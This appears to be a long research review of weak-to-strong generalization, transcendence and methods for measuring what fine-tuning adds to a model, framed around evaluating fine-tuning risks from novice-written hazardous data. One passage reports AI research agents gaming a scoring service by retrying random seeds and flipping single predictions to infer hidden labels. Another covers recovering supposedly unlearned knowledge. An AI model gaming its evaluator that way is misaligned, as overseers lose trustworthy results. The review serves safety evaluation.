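In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set up the standard experiment. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. To measure how well the larger model could do with correct labels, they fine-tuned another copy of it on those.

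They compared the three scores using performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (fine-tuned model's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60, the larger model trained on its labels scores 72 and the larger model's ceiling is 80, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12/20, or 60%. A PGR of zero means the larger model only matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 100% means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the larger model's score.

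Like the ratio Hase and colleagues used, PGR doesn't measure how good the model is. Scores of 10, 16 and 20 also give 60%, though the model scoring 16 still fails most of the test. The data author's gain is the model's rise above their own score, which is 6 points here and 12 in the earlier example.

Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of a human supervisor to study whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A novice who trains a capable model on a hazardous skill is in much the same position as the small model.

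The models were in the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. They are now three years old, so the percentages are out of date.

| Task | PGR after ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of using a larger model with the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest models | PGR rose |
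| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | PGR fell |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | PGR stayed low |

The larger model beat its supervisor in almost every setting. But on chess puzzles, it recovered a smaller share of the performance gap as that gap widened, so a stronger model doesn't always make up for a weaker data author. Passing the labels through a series of intermediate-sized models, each training the next, improved the chess results. In early trials, this helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all on chatbot replies.

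### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Fine-tuning pushes a model to reproduce its training labels, including the wrong ones. In these experiments, the larger model agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have copied some of the errors. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, this kind of training should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

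When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell during the model's first pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak raised PGR by 15 percentage points on the language questions. But the researchers could find the peak only by checking against correct answers, which a novice may not have.

They also tried a training objective that rewarded the larger model for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest model, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The new objective did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the two models were close in size.

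This method relies on the model's judgment being better than the labels. That was probably true here, because on many of the language questions the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels. The knowledge was already easy to elicit, and Burns and colleagues say that a weak supervisor only has to elicit what the strong model knows.

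They note that their results may be too optimistic for their own purpose, one reason being that the models' pretraining text included work by capable people, whereas nobody will have written down examples of superhuman performance to train a future system on. This is less of a flaw when applying the results to a novice with a downloaded model, because that model was also trained on what experts wrote, unless its developer filtered that material out.

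### When disagreement is a good sign

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a theorem that ties the strong model's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor:

strong model's error ≤ supervisor's error − strong model's disagreement with the supervisor's labels

Each of these quantities is an average squared difference. Suppose the right answer to four questions is always 10, and the supervisor answers 9, 13, 11 and 15. The supervisor's squared errors are 1, 9, 1 and 25, which average 9. Suppose also that the strong model can only learn to give the same answer every time. The answer that best fits the supervisor's labels is their average, 12, so the model's squared error is 4. Its squared differences from the labels are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5. The supervisor's error of 9 minus the disagreement of 5 is 4, which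 matches the theorem.

The strong model learned the supervisor's tendency to answer 2 too high, but not the scatter in the supervisor's answers, because it had no way to reproduce the scatter.

The theorem assumes that the answers are numbers and that errors are measured by squared difference. It also assumes that the rules the model can learn form a convex set, meaning that if the model can learn two rules, it can also learn any blend of them. This holds when fine-tuning adjusts only the last layer, but generally not when it adjusts all the weights. Finally, the theorem assumes that one of the rules the model can learn is exactly right, and that the model finds the rule that best fits the labels over all possible questions.

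Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions in a second theorem. The guarantee then weakens by two amounts. The first shrinks as the model's best available rule gets closer to the truth. The second shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows, and halving it takes 16 times as many examples. In their experiments, the measured gain closely matched the disagreement.

The assumption that matters most for the objection is that the model can learn the right rule. Suppose the model in the example could learn only numbers up to 5. It would settle on 5, and its disagreement with the labels would rise to 54, but its error would be 25, far worse than the supervisor's 9. A model may disagree with a novice because it has learned a more accurate rule or because it can't learn the task. The theorem guarantees a gain only when something close to the right answer is already available to the model,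 and a language model gets most of what makes it available from pretraining.

### Equally accurate supervisors with different results

A supervisor's usefulness depends on whether its errors cancel out as well as on how large they are. If the labels in the example were 7, 13, 7 and 13, the supervisor's average squared error would still be 9, but the model would learn their average, 10, which is correct. If all four labels were 13, the average squared error would again be 9, but the model would learn 13 and have the same error.

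Li and Cai (2026) prove this more generally in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for models that learn linearly, such as those where fine-tuning fits only a final layer. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but a model trained on one group's data has an error of 3, while a model trained on the other's has an error of 6. A model's error depends on which of its supervisors' errors it can reproduce.

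They also prove that nobody can tell from the labels alone whether the training has helped. The labels 9, 13, 11 and 15 look the same whether the right answer is 10 or 12. In their own example, the same labels and trained model are consistent with two possible truths, and training lowers the error by 3 under one but raises it by 1 under the other. Comparing several supervisors doesn't solve this, because comparison can't detect a mistake they all make.

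Some correct answers can be enough to choose between supervisors. In Li and Cai's analysis, the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how similar their results are, and doesn't grow with the complexity of the strong model. So a group of novices may need someone who knows a few right answers, even if that person could not have written the whole dataset.

*Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of correctly labelled examples to train a program that predicts which of the weak supervisor's labels are reliable, then trains the strong model only on those. According to earlier work it cites, weak labels fall short because they pass on the supervisor's errors and leave out aspects of the task that the supervisor can't represent. Filtering can help with the first problem but not the second, because it can't add information that no label contains.

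### Later experiments and theory

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of language models on 15 datasets. The strong model gained more on tasks where its answers differed more from its supervisor's, after allowing for how often two models of their accuracy would agree by chance. They attribute this to each model knowing things the other didn't. If so, the supervisor taught the strong model something new as well as drawing out what it already knew.

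Theoretical work from 2026 puts more emphasis on what the strong model learned in pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified learner can surpass its supervisor if pretraining has placed it close enough to the solution. The paper builds on earlier proofs that learning fails from a random start. In this analysis, performance improves at first and then levels off at a limit set by the supervisor's bias, its consistent tendency to err in one direction. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also attributes the gain to drawing out the strong model's latent knowledge.

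*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds, in a simple mathematical model, that more data from a weak supervisor can help or harm the strong model. Under some conditions, the strong model improves on its supervisor only if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. Under others, it needs a minimum number of labels, and beyond that more are better. A novice who keeps adding examples could therefore make the model worse, as training for too long did in experiments by Burns and colleagues.

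The highest recent PGR comes from an Anthropic experiment that used AI agents as researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. The task was again to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 97%.

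The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a service that held the correct answers and returned the PGR, which is help that novices would lack. Some exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping the best, or by changing one prediction at a time to work out the right label. The best method still carried over to new tasks in checking maths and code. Another worked on maths but failed on code, where the strong model's own unaided guesses were much weaker.

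When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the score rose by half a point, within the margin of error. They suspect they did not draw out the model's own judgments well enough. The result leaves open whether a PGR near 100% is possible outside the small models the agents used to develop their methods.

### A chess model that beat its players

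The weak-to-strong experiments used small models in place of less-skilled people. Researchers can use chess to run the test with real people, because players have published a huge number of games and each player has a rating.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as transcending its data authors only if its average test score is higher than the best author's.

They first prove that plain imitation can't make a model more skilled than the best person it learns from. Suppose several authors answer the same kinds of questions equally often, and a model learns from unlimited data to give each answer as often as the authors do. The model's behaviour is then the average of theirs, and so is its expected score, which therefore can't exceed the best author's. If three authors have expected scores of 50, 60 and 70, the model's is 60.

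The result depends on how the model chooses from the answers it has learned. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. At a temperature of 1, it picks each answer with the probability it assigned, and near zero, it almost always picks the most likely one.

Training a model on several people's data works like a vote among them. Suppose that in a certain chess position, each of three players makes the right move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular blunder. If each has a different blunder, the combined data contains the right move 40% of the time and each blunder 20% of the time. A model that always picks the likeliest move is then right every time, although each player was right only 40% of the time. If all three have the same blunder, it appears in 60% of the data, and the model makes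 it every time.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters from scratch on games from Lichess, a free chess site. The models saw only the moves and results, never the players' ratings or the rules. The researchers trained each model on games by players below a certain rating, then rated the model over 300 games against a chess program.

| Highest player rating in the training data | Model's rating when it picked the likeliest move |
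|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | Did not surpass its players |

The improvement came from better moves in a minority of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of its moves that matched the chess program's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that a weak player can play reasonably well until one blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

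### Why the strongest players' data did not help

Zhang and colleagues think the model trained on players up to 1500 failed because its data was less diverse. They found that in positions common enough to compare players' choices, moves became less varied as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes. The difference between 1500 and 2000 players may be less random, because the 1500 players may share the same gaps in understanding.

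The evidence for this explanation is limited, because it compares only three datasets and the measure of variety leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. But it agrees with the mathematics, since a vote has no advantage over a single voter when all the voters make the same choice.

The researchers caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. Even under the lowest skill limit in the training data, the players knew plenty of chess and could play complete games, and the collection the data came from contains about a billion games. A few novices writing about an unfamiliar hazardous task would produce much less data, and possibly much less correct data for a majority vote to draw on.

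### How much a majority can gain

Suppose eleven authors write about a procedure with ten steps, and each step is a choice between two options. Each author picks the right option 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. For a majority to be right, at least six must be right, and the probability of that is

Σ (from *k* = 6 to 11) C(11, *k*) × 0.6*ᵏ* × 0.4¹¹⁻*ᵏ* ≈ 0.75

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* authors out of eleven. A single author gets all ten steps right with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The majority does so with a probability of about 0.75¹⁰, or 6%.

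So the vote makes complete success about ten times as likely, but it still fails 94% of the time. With 101 such authors, the majority would be right about 98% of the time on each step and about 80% of the time on the whole procedure.

This gain depends on the errors being independent. If the eleven authors learned from the same mistaken source and always give the same answers, the majority is right only as often as any one of them, and adding more authors who used that source doesn't help.

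When many authors share a misconception, a vote among them can be less accurate than a single author. Suppose each author is right 70% of the time on eight steps, but only 20% of the time on the other two, where the wrong option looks more plausible. Each author's average accuracy over the ten steps is still 60%.

| How the eleven authors make mistakes | One author gets all ten steps right | The majority gets all ten steps right |
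|---|---|---|
| Independently, and equally often on every step | 0.6% | 6% |
| Always the same mistakes as each other | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Independently, but most are wrong on two of the steps | 0.23% | 0.007% |

In the last row, the majority is right 92% of the time on each easier step but only about 1% of the time on each harder one. An author working alone sometimes gets a harder step right by giving an unpopular answer, which the vote almost always discards.

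### Authors who know different things

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the chess work to facts the model could not already have known. They made up thousands of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated authors who held a mix of true and false beliefs about them. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on paragraphs from these simulated authors.

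When each of 100 authors got only 20% of the facts right, the model still answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The right answer could still be the most common one because the wrong answers were random and rarely matched each other. This differs from the two-way choice above, where authors who are usually wrong produce a majority that is usually wrong.

The model learned these facts from the training data, because they appeared nowhere in its pretraining. This makes the result stronger evidence against the objection than the results from Burns and colleagues, in which the model probably had the knowledge already. However, anyone with the dataset could have counted the answers and picked the most common. The model outperformed each person who wrote the data, but it may have added little to what they had collectively written.

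Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions. They tested another way for a model to succeed in that case, in which each author knows a small area well and writes mostly about it. Even when each author knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, provided there were enough authors. The model did better the more strictly the authors kept to what they knew.

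*REALM* (2026) points out that ordinary fine-tuning treats every author as equally reliable, so the model learns the errors of the least expert ones. Authors who write confidently about things they don't understand would therefore do more damage than authors who leave those things out.

A harder test used questions that no author could answer alone. For example, one author might know which country a person was born in and another might know who leads that country. Naming the leader of the person's birth country requires both facts. Abreu and colleagues used a newer model with a billion parameters and gave it 80,000 examples of two-part questions that a single author could answer. The model then correctly answered 34% of the questions that required two authors' knowledge, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right.

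This is better evidence than Clay and colleagues' maths experiment that a model can combine fragments of knowledge from different people, as in the example of five people who each know four steps. But the model combined only two facts at a time, and both were short statements that fit together neatly.

### What this means for hazardous data written by novices

Novices could train a model to outperform them, depending on whether they make different mistakes from one another and whether the model already has the knowledge they lack.

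| | The model already has the knowledge | The model lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Novices make different mistakes | The model can probably outperform them | The most common answer may be right if enough novices know part of the task |
| Novices make the same mistakes | The model may correct the mistakes or copy them | The model will probably learn the mistakes |

The experiments with language questions support the top left entry, at least when small models stand in for novices. But in the case that entry describes, the novices' data may hardly matter, because if the ability is easy to elicit, a few correct examples from a public source might work better than hundreds of bad ones.

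The evidence for the top right entry comes from chess players and simulated authors. The entry holds only if novices know something, because when authors guess at random between two options, the majority is right half the time. A novice who has never done a task may be guessing at random on the steps that are hardest to look up.

Novices are likely to share some mistakes because they tend to consult the same popular websites and have the same wrong intuitions, and many would now ask an AI model to write the examples. Asking several models may not help much, because Goel and colleagues found that leading language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

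Evaluators could measure this without training anything. Goel and colleagues build on an older statistic that compares how often two people or models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two novices who are each right 60% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 52% of questions by chance (0.6² + 0.4²). If the observed figure is 76%, their similarity is 0.5, which is the excess over chance (0.24) divided by the largest possible excess (0.48). A vote among novices could help if this value is near 0, but not if it is near 1. A harmless test in the same field, with known answers, would be enough to compare novices.

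None of these studies had human novices write training data for a hazardous task, so applying their results to that case is extrapolation. *DC-W2S* (2026), the closest in subject, uses unreliable labels to train models to judge individual steps of biological reasoning. It uses only the most useful parts of the noisy data.

A vote also works best when each answer can stand alone, as a chess move or a single fact can, but the steps of a practical procedure often depend on each other. One cook may bake a cake briefly in a hot oven and another slowly in a cooler one, and both cakes turn out well. A model that takes the most common temperature from one group of recipes and the most common baking time from another could ruin the cake, even though every recipe in its training data was correct.

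## How to measure what a model adds to its training data

A model can outperform each person who wrote its training data and still add little to what they knew together, so its test score alone doesn't measure how much it contributed. Researchers can estimate the contribution by measuring how much information the training supplied and attributing whatever else the skill requires to the model. They can also give the same data to another model, or to a person, and compare the results.

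### Counting bits during training

Earlier examples assumed that selecting a procedure takes 10 bits and spelling one out takes 3,000. Donoway and colleagues introduced excess description length (EDL), which estimates such a number for a real training run. EDL is the number of bits of generalizable information a model absorbs from its training data.

To calculate it, evaluators give the model a training question and record its loss on the correct answer before training on that answer. The loss is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct answer, so a probability of 1/16 means a loss of 4 bits. The evaluators then train the model on the answer and move on to the next question.

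After the model has seen every example once, the evaluators add up the losses. They may train it further on the same data. They then test the finished model on new questions of the same kind and work out its average loss:

EDL = sum of the losses recorded before training on each example − (number of examples × final average test loss)

Suppose the losses on five examples are 4, 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 bits, which add up to 8, and the finished model's average test loss is 0.4 bits, or 2 bits over five examples. EDL is then 8 − 2 = 6 bits. The subtraction removes the uncertainty about new answers that remains after training.

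Donoway and colleagues explain the sum as the length of a message. Alice has the five questions and answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have the same untrained model. Because the model can partly predict the answers, Alice can compress them into about 8 bits. Bob decodes each answer, trains his copy on it exactly as Alice did, and ends up with the same trained model. Sending him the weights directly could have taken billions of bits.

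Bob already has the questions and the training settings, so EDL doesn't count them. If a data author puts some of the hazardous knowledge into the questions, EDL leaves that knowledge out.

### Random answers and unfamiliar formats

EDL should be about zero when the data contains nothing general to learn. For example, if the answers to 100 four-option questions are chosen at random, a model that assigns equal probability to each option has a loss of 2 bits per question, or 200 bits in total. It may memorize the answers over several passes, but that doesn't help with new questions, where its average loss is still 2 bits. EDL is then 200 − (100 × 2) = 0.

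When Donoway and colleagues shuffled the answers in their training data, EDL fell to nearly zero. It can become negative if memorizing random answers makes the model confidently wrong about new examples.

The calculation assumes that the model predicts one of four letters from the start. If it predicts a full sentence instead, its loss on the first few letters will be high even when they are random, and it will quickly learn to give a letter. Learning only this format also lowers its loss on new questions, so it could raise EDL whether or not the model has knowledge of a hazardous subject.

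Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the words that carry the answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand. If 2 of the 6 bits in the worked example came from learning the format, only 4 would concern the skill. Models learn formats quickly, so format learning distorts the measurement most when the dataset is very small. Very small datasets also make a fine-tuning evaluation most alarming.

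### How EDL grows with the dataset

Evaluators can repeat the training with datasets of different sizes to help tell whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches it. When fine-tuning elicits an ability, the first few examples supply most of the useful information, so EDL per example falls from the start. When it teaches one, EDL per example may rise at first, because the model has to learn many pieces of knowledge before it can answer most new questions.

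Donoway and colleagues illustrate teaching with a skill made of separate pieces, where each training example shows one piece at random. The table applies their formula to a skill made of 100 unrelated 10-bit facts, and compares this case with one where a model picks the right procedure out of 1,024 after one example.

| Number of examples | EDL per example, new skill | EDL per example, existing skill |
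|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 100 | 2.6 bits | 0.1 bits |
| 180 | 3.0 bits | 0.06 bits |
| 1,000 | 1.0 bits | 0.01 bits |

For the new skill, EDL per example peaks at about 180 examples, when the model has been trained on more than 80 of the facts. After that, most examples repeat facts it has already learned.

A low EDL can mislead on its own. After ten examples of the new skill, the model has learned about 95 bits about particular facts. Those facts cover only about a tenth of the test questions, so the average test loss is still about 9 bits, and total EDL is only about 5 bits. That is less than the 10 bits for the existing skill, even though the model started with none of the facts. Evaluators therefore have to compare EDL with the improvement in performance, which is small for the new skill at this point and complete for the existing one.

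*Bits That Count*, an ICML 2026 paper, found that EDL differs by orders of magnitude between elicitation and teaching in real models, and that it also grows differently in the two cases.

The best evidence that the patterns reflect prior knowledge is Donoway and colleagues' multiplication experiment, in which teaching a model the skill beforehand switched the related task's EDL pattern from teaching to elicitation. Evaluators testing an ordinary model on a hazardous skill have no record of what the model already knew. Learning the format can also look like elicitation, because it can make EDL per example fall at first even when the skill is new.

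### What EDL leaves out

EDL depends on the training algorithm. Suppose that smaller weight updates make the model in the worked example learn more slowly, with losses of 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2 bits. After further passes through the data, it reaches the same average test loss of 0.4. The five losses now add up to 15 bits, so EDL is 13 instead of 6, although the data and the final test loss are the same.

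Donoway and colleagues regard this as a real difference in how efficiently models learn with the two methods. They advise using the same method throughout a comparison, so evaluators shouldn't compare EDL values from laboratories that trained their models differently. They also recommend reporting a margin of error, because the result varies with the examples sampled.

So far the theory covers only training on worked answers. For reward-based training, Morris and colleagues use a limit of one bit per right-or-wrong score. On GSM8K, they trained for three passes through 7,500 problems and scored four answers per problem in each pass, so the 90,000 scores carried at most 90,000 bits. This limit is loose, since their 13 trained parameters could store only 208 bits.

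EDL doesn't measure danger either. It averages over all the test questions, so a rule that saves 5 bits on 1% of them improves the average loss by only 0.05 bits, even if that rule is the step that makes a hazardous procedure work. A model can also absorb thousands of bits about harmless details.

EDL doesn't measure human expertise, which is its most important omission for the objection about data authors. It measures how improbable an answer is under the model, not how hard the answer was for a person to produce. A six-digit number that the model can't predict takes about 20 bits to specify, whether someone made it up in a second or spent a year measuring it in a laboratory. An answer that took an expert a week to find may take few bits if the model already gave it a fairly high probability. To relate bits to expertise, evaluators would have to record who wrote each answer, how long it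 took and what sources they used.

### Counting the parameters that training changes

Another way to limit the information a model can absorb is to let training change only a few of its parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grew. This pattern held across subjects, model families and sizes, including models that reason before answering.

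We can judge whether so few parameters could hold a new skill by converting them into bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that full fine-tuning can store about 3.95 bits per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters hold about 400 bits. The 3,000-bit procedure from the earlier example would need about 760 parameters, so 100 could at most select a procedure the model already had.

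The rate is an average over whole models, so a few parameters might hold more. But at 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, which is still too few.

Closing 95% of the gap could take 10,000 parameters, which at 3.95 bits each could hold about 40,000 bits, or more than ten such procedures. The last part of the improvement could have come from either elicitation or teaching, because the parameter count shows how much new knowledge the model had room for but not whether it stored any.

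Donoway and colleagues combine the two approaches by dividing EDL by the number of trained parameters. Training only a small add-on to the model performed worse than full fine-tuning once this ratio passed a threshold. The threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. Donoway and colleagues don't yet have a theoretical explanation for these values, so a threshold that holds for arithmetic may not hold for a hazardous skill.

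### The same data on different models

If the data supplied all of the skill, different models should gain about equally from the same data. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 worked solutions in which DeepSeek R1 had written out its reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning ability, while the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models gained little or got worse.

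A larger model also gives training more parameters to adjust, which might have explained the result. But the largest model still improved substantially when the researchers trained only a small add-on with 0.03% as many adjustable parameters. They suggest that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models.

The smaller models' losses on held-out examples improved, even though their reasoning scores barely rose or fell. They got better at predicting what a reasoning trace looks like, but not much better at solving problems. EDL also relies on such losses, so a model can absorb generalizable bits, as EDL measures them, without gaining any useful skill.

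The result also doesn't rule out that small models can learn from such data. He, Shafique and colleagues (2025), in *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, trained two small models on growing amounts of another model's reasoning about programming problems. Performance first dropped, then rose steadily. Training on 29 traces may have left the smaller Qwen models in a similar dip. Evaluators should therefore compare models at several dataset sizes.

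Models of different sizes also learn at different speeds, whatever the subject. Kane and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing matched pairs of models in which only one already had the hidden behaviour. Evaluators could do the same by teaching a harmless part of a hazardous subject to one of two copies of a model, then fine-tuning both on the same examples.

### The model and the people who wrote its data

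To find out whether a model can do more than the people who wrote its training data, evaluators can give both the same test. The questions have to be new to both, and the writers should have the same time and sources they had when writing the data. A writer who spent a day on each answer with a library at hand will do worse in a one-hour exam from memory, which would make the model look better than it should.

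When several authors write the training data, the model's score should be compared with the score of their most common answers as well as with the best author's score. If the best author scores 65, the model 70, and the most common answers 72, the model outscores every author but adds less than simply counting their answers would. Luck can also inflate the best author's score, especially when it is the top result among 20 people on a short test. Testing that author again would give a fairer figure.

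The comparison also needs the unmodified model's score. If that model already scored 70, it was better than its data authors before any fine-tuning, and their data added nothing. Performance gap recovered (PGR) leaves out this score, so it can't be used to detect such a case.

This test suits a small group who wrote a dataset on purpose, but it is impractical for published data, such as the 24,453 papers that O'Brien and colleagues used.

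### Reading the data instead of training on it

A dataset-only baseline is how well a person or an unmodified model performs when given the training data to read. For a model, evaluators can put the dataset in the prompt. If the model then does as well as the fine-tuned version, fine-tuning has added nothing beyond what it gains from reading the data.

The model itself could still add something. In the earlier 100-point example, a novice scored 45 after reading the dataset and 70 with the fine-tuned model. Suppose the novice could also score 68 by giving the unmodified model the dataset in its prompt. Of the 25-point gain over reading, 23 points would come from having a model and only 2 from fine-tuning. An evaluator who tested only the novice reading the dataset, or only the novice using the prompted model, couldn't calculate both figures.

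For a fair comparison, the prompted model should have the whole dataset where possible and the same freedom to reason and use tools as the fine-tuned model. The test with the hidden city of Paris met neither condition. Refusals can distort this comparison, as they do other scores, so evaluators should first train the baseline model to stop refusing, using data that contains no information about the subject.

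The 300 worked answers about locks might fit in a prompt, but O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens would not. With that much text, the unmodified model needs a search tool, and its score then depends partly on how well it searches. Evaluators can separate its ability to search from its ability to use what it finds by also testing it with the relevant passage already in the prompt. If it succeeds with the passage but fails with the search tool, it is having trouble finding the information.

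### Testing on facts kept out of training

When a dataset contains only some of a set of unrelated facts, correct answers about the rest must come from the model or from guessing. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) used this to test unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge. In the paper's example, no collection of other facts would let someone work out that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949.

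They applied three unlearning methods to Meta's Llama 3 8B. They then fine-tuned it on 628 questions about things it was supposed to have forgotten and tested it on 157 others. The questions covered the years of major events, academic subjects and hazardous topics. The questions on hazardous topics came from WMDP, which they filtered to reduce overlap.

They compared the result with the original model after the same fine-tuning:

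recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts / original model's accuracy on them

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Most of the information was still in the model, and fine-tuning on other facts had made it accessible again.

The ratio somewhat overstates the unlearned model's recovery because it doesn't subtract correct guesses. If the original model gets 60% of four-option questions right and the unlearned one gets 52.8%, the recovery rate is 88%. Guessing alone would be expected to get 25%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the rate to 27.8/35, or about 79%, which would still be a large recovery.

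The method works only if the training facts don't help a model guess the held-out ones. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented birth years for made-up people and fine-tuned a model on some of them, when it had never seen any. Its best accuracy on the held-out people was 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The check matters because Feng and colleagues' small model did improve on questions about fictitious authors it had never encountered.

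Invented facts have a drawback too, because researchers who test only on them may conclude that unlearning works better than it does. When Deeb and Roger taught the birth years to a model and then removed them, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. They suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial than knowledge from pretraining and so easier to erase.

In another test, they trained a model to hide some people's birth years but still give other people's. Its accuracy was 35% for the hidden group and 82% for the rest. Fine-tuning on some of the hidden birth years brought accuracy on the remaining hidden ones back to 83%, so the method can work even when a model hides facts selectively.

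An evaluator could use the same design for a risk assessment by fine-tuning a model on part of a hazardous subject and testing it on unrelated facts from another part. If it did much better than a model with no prior training on the subject, it must have learned many of the held-out facts before fine-tuning, so whoever wrote the dataset would not have had to supply them.

A low score would be harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger point out that each fact might be hidden in a separate place in the model, so recovering some wouldn't help recover the others. They also say the method doesn't cover skills such as coding, because examples of some coding tasks teach methods that help with others. The method can therefore show that a model contained the facts a procedure depends on, but not that it could carry out the procedure.

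### Arbitrary answers as a control

For skills, evaluators can instead check how much a training method could achieve by memorization alone. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced such a check for probes, which are small programs trained to read information from a language model's internal activity, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If a probe is accurate, the language model may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned them itself. Evaluators who fine-tune a model face much the same problem in separating what the model already had from what the training supplied.

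In Hewitt and Liang's control task, every word gets one of 45 labels at random and keeps it wherever it appears. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can only memorize them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Complex | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
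| Complex, but with much less internal capacity | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did about equally well on the real task. But the complex probe could memorize nearly all the random labels, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the language model. Training on fewer sentences also made probes more selective on this task, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary labels.

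Memorizing doesn't help with the shuffled answers that give an EDL of zero, because the test questions are new. In a control task, however, words from the training data reappear in the test, so the score shows how much the probe can memorize.

An evaluator could fine-tune one copy of a model on the correct codes for a set of medical terms and another on the same codes shuffled among those terms. If both copies learned equally fast, the model's success with the correct codes would show only that it can memorize. If the first copy learned faster, the model probably already knew something about the correct codes.

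The choice of control affects the result. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the control task unnaturally simple. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorization.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score measures only the probe. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a random language model replaced the trained one, so the trained model's internal activity had evidently helped the probe memorize. In a fine-tuning test, subtracting the control score might similarly remove part of what the model contributes.

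A more careful control keeps the easy clues and removes only the information of interest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a model's internal states lead to success. A probe could do well by learning that some positions in the text have higher success rates, so the control shuffled outcomes among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 main probes did better on the real outcomes than on the shuffled ones. An evaluator could likewise shuffle answers within each type of question, which would preserve the format and the mix of answers.

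*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) evaluates a probe by how compactly it can encode the labels instead of by its accuracy, and argues that this removes the need to tune the probe's size. Donoway and colleagues based EDL partly on this work.

### What each measure can show

| Measure | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Excess description length (EDL) | How many bits of generalizable information did the model absorb from the answers? | How dangerous the skill is, or how much expertise the answers took to write |
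| Number of trained parameters | Is the change to the model large enough to hold the whole skill? | Whether a large change elicited the skill or taught it |
| The same data on different models | Does the gain depend on what the model had before? | Which difference between the models caused the gain, unless they are closely matched |
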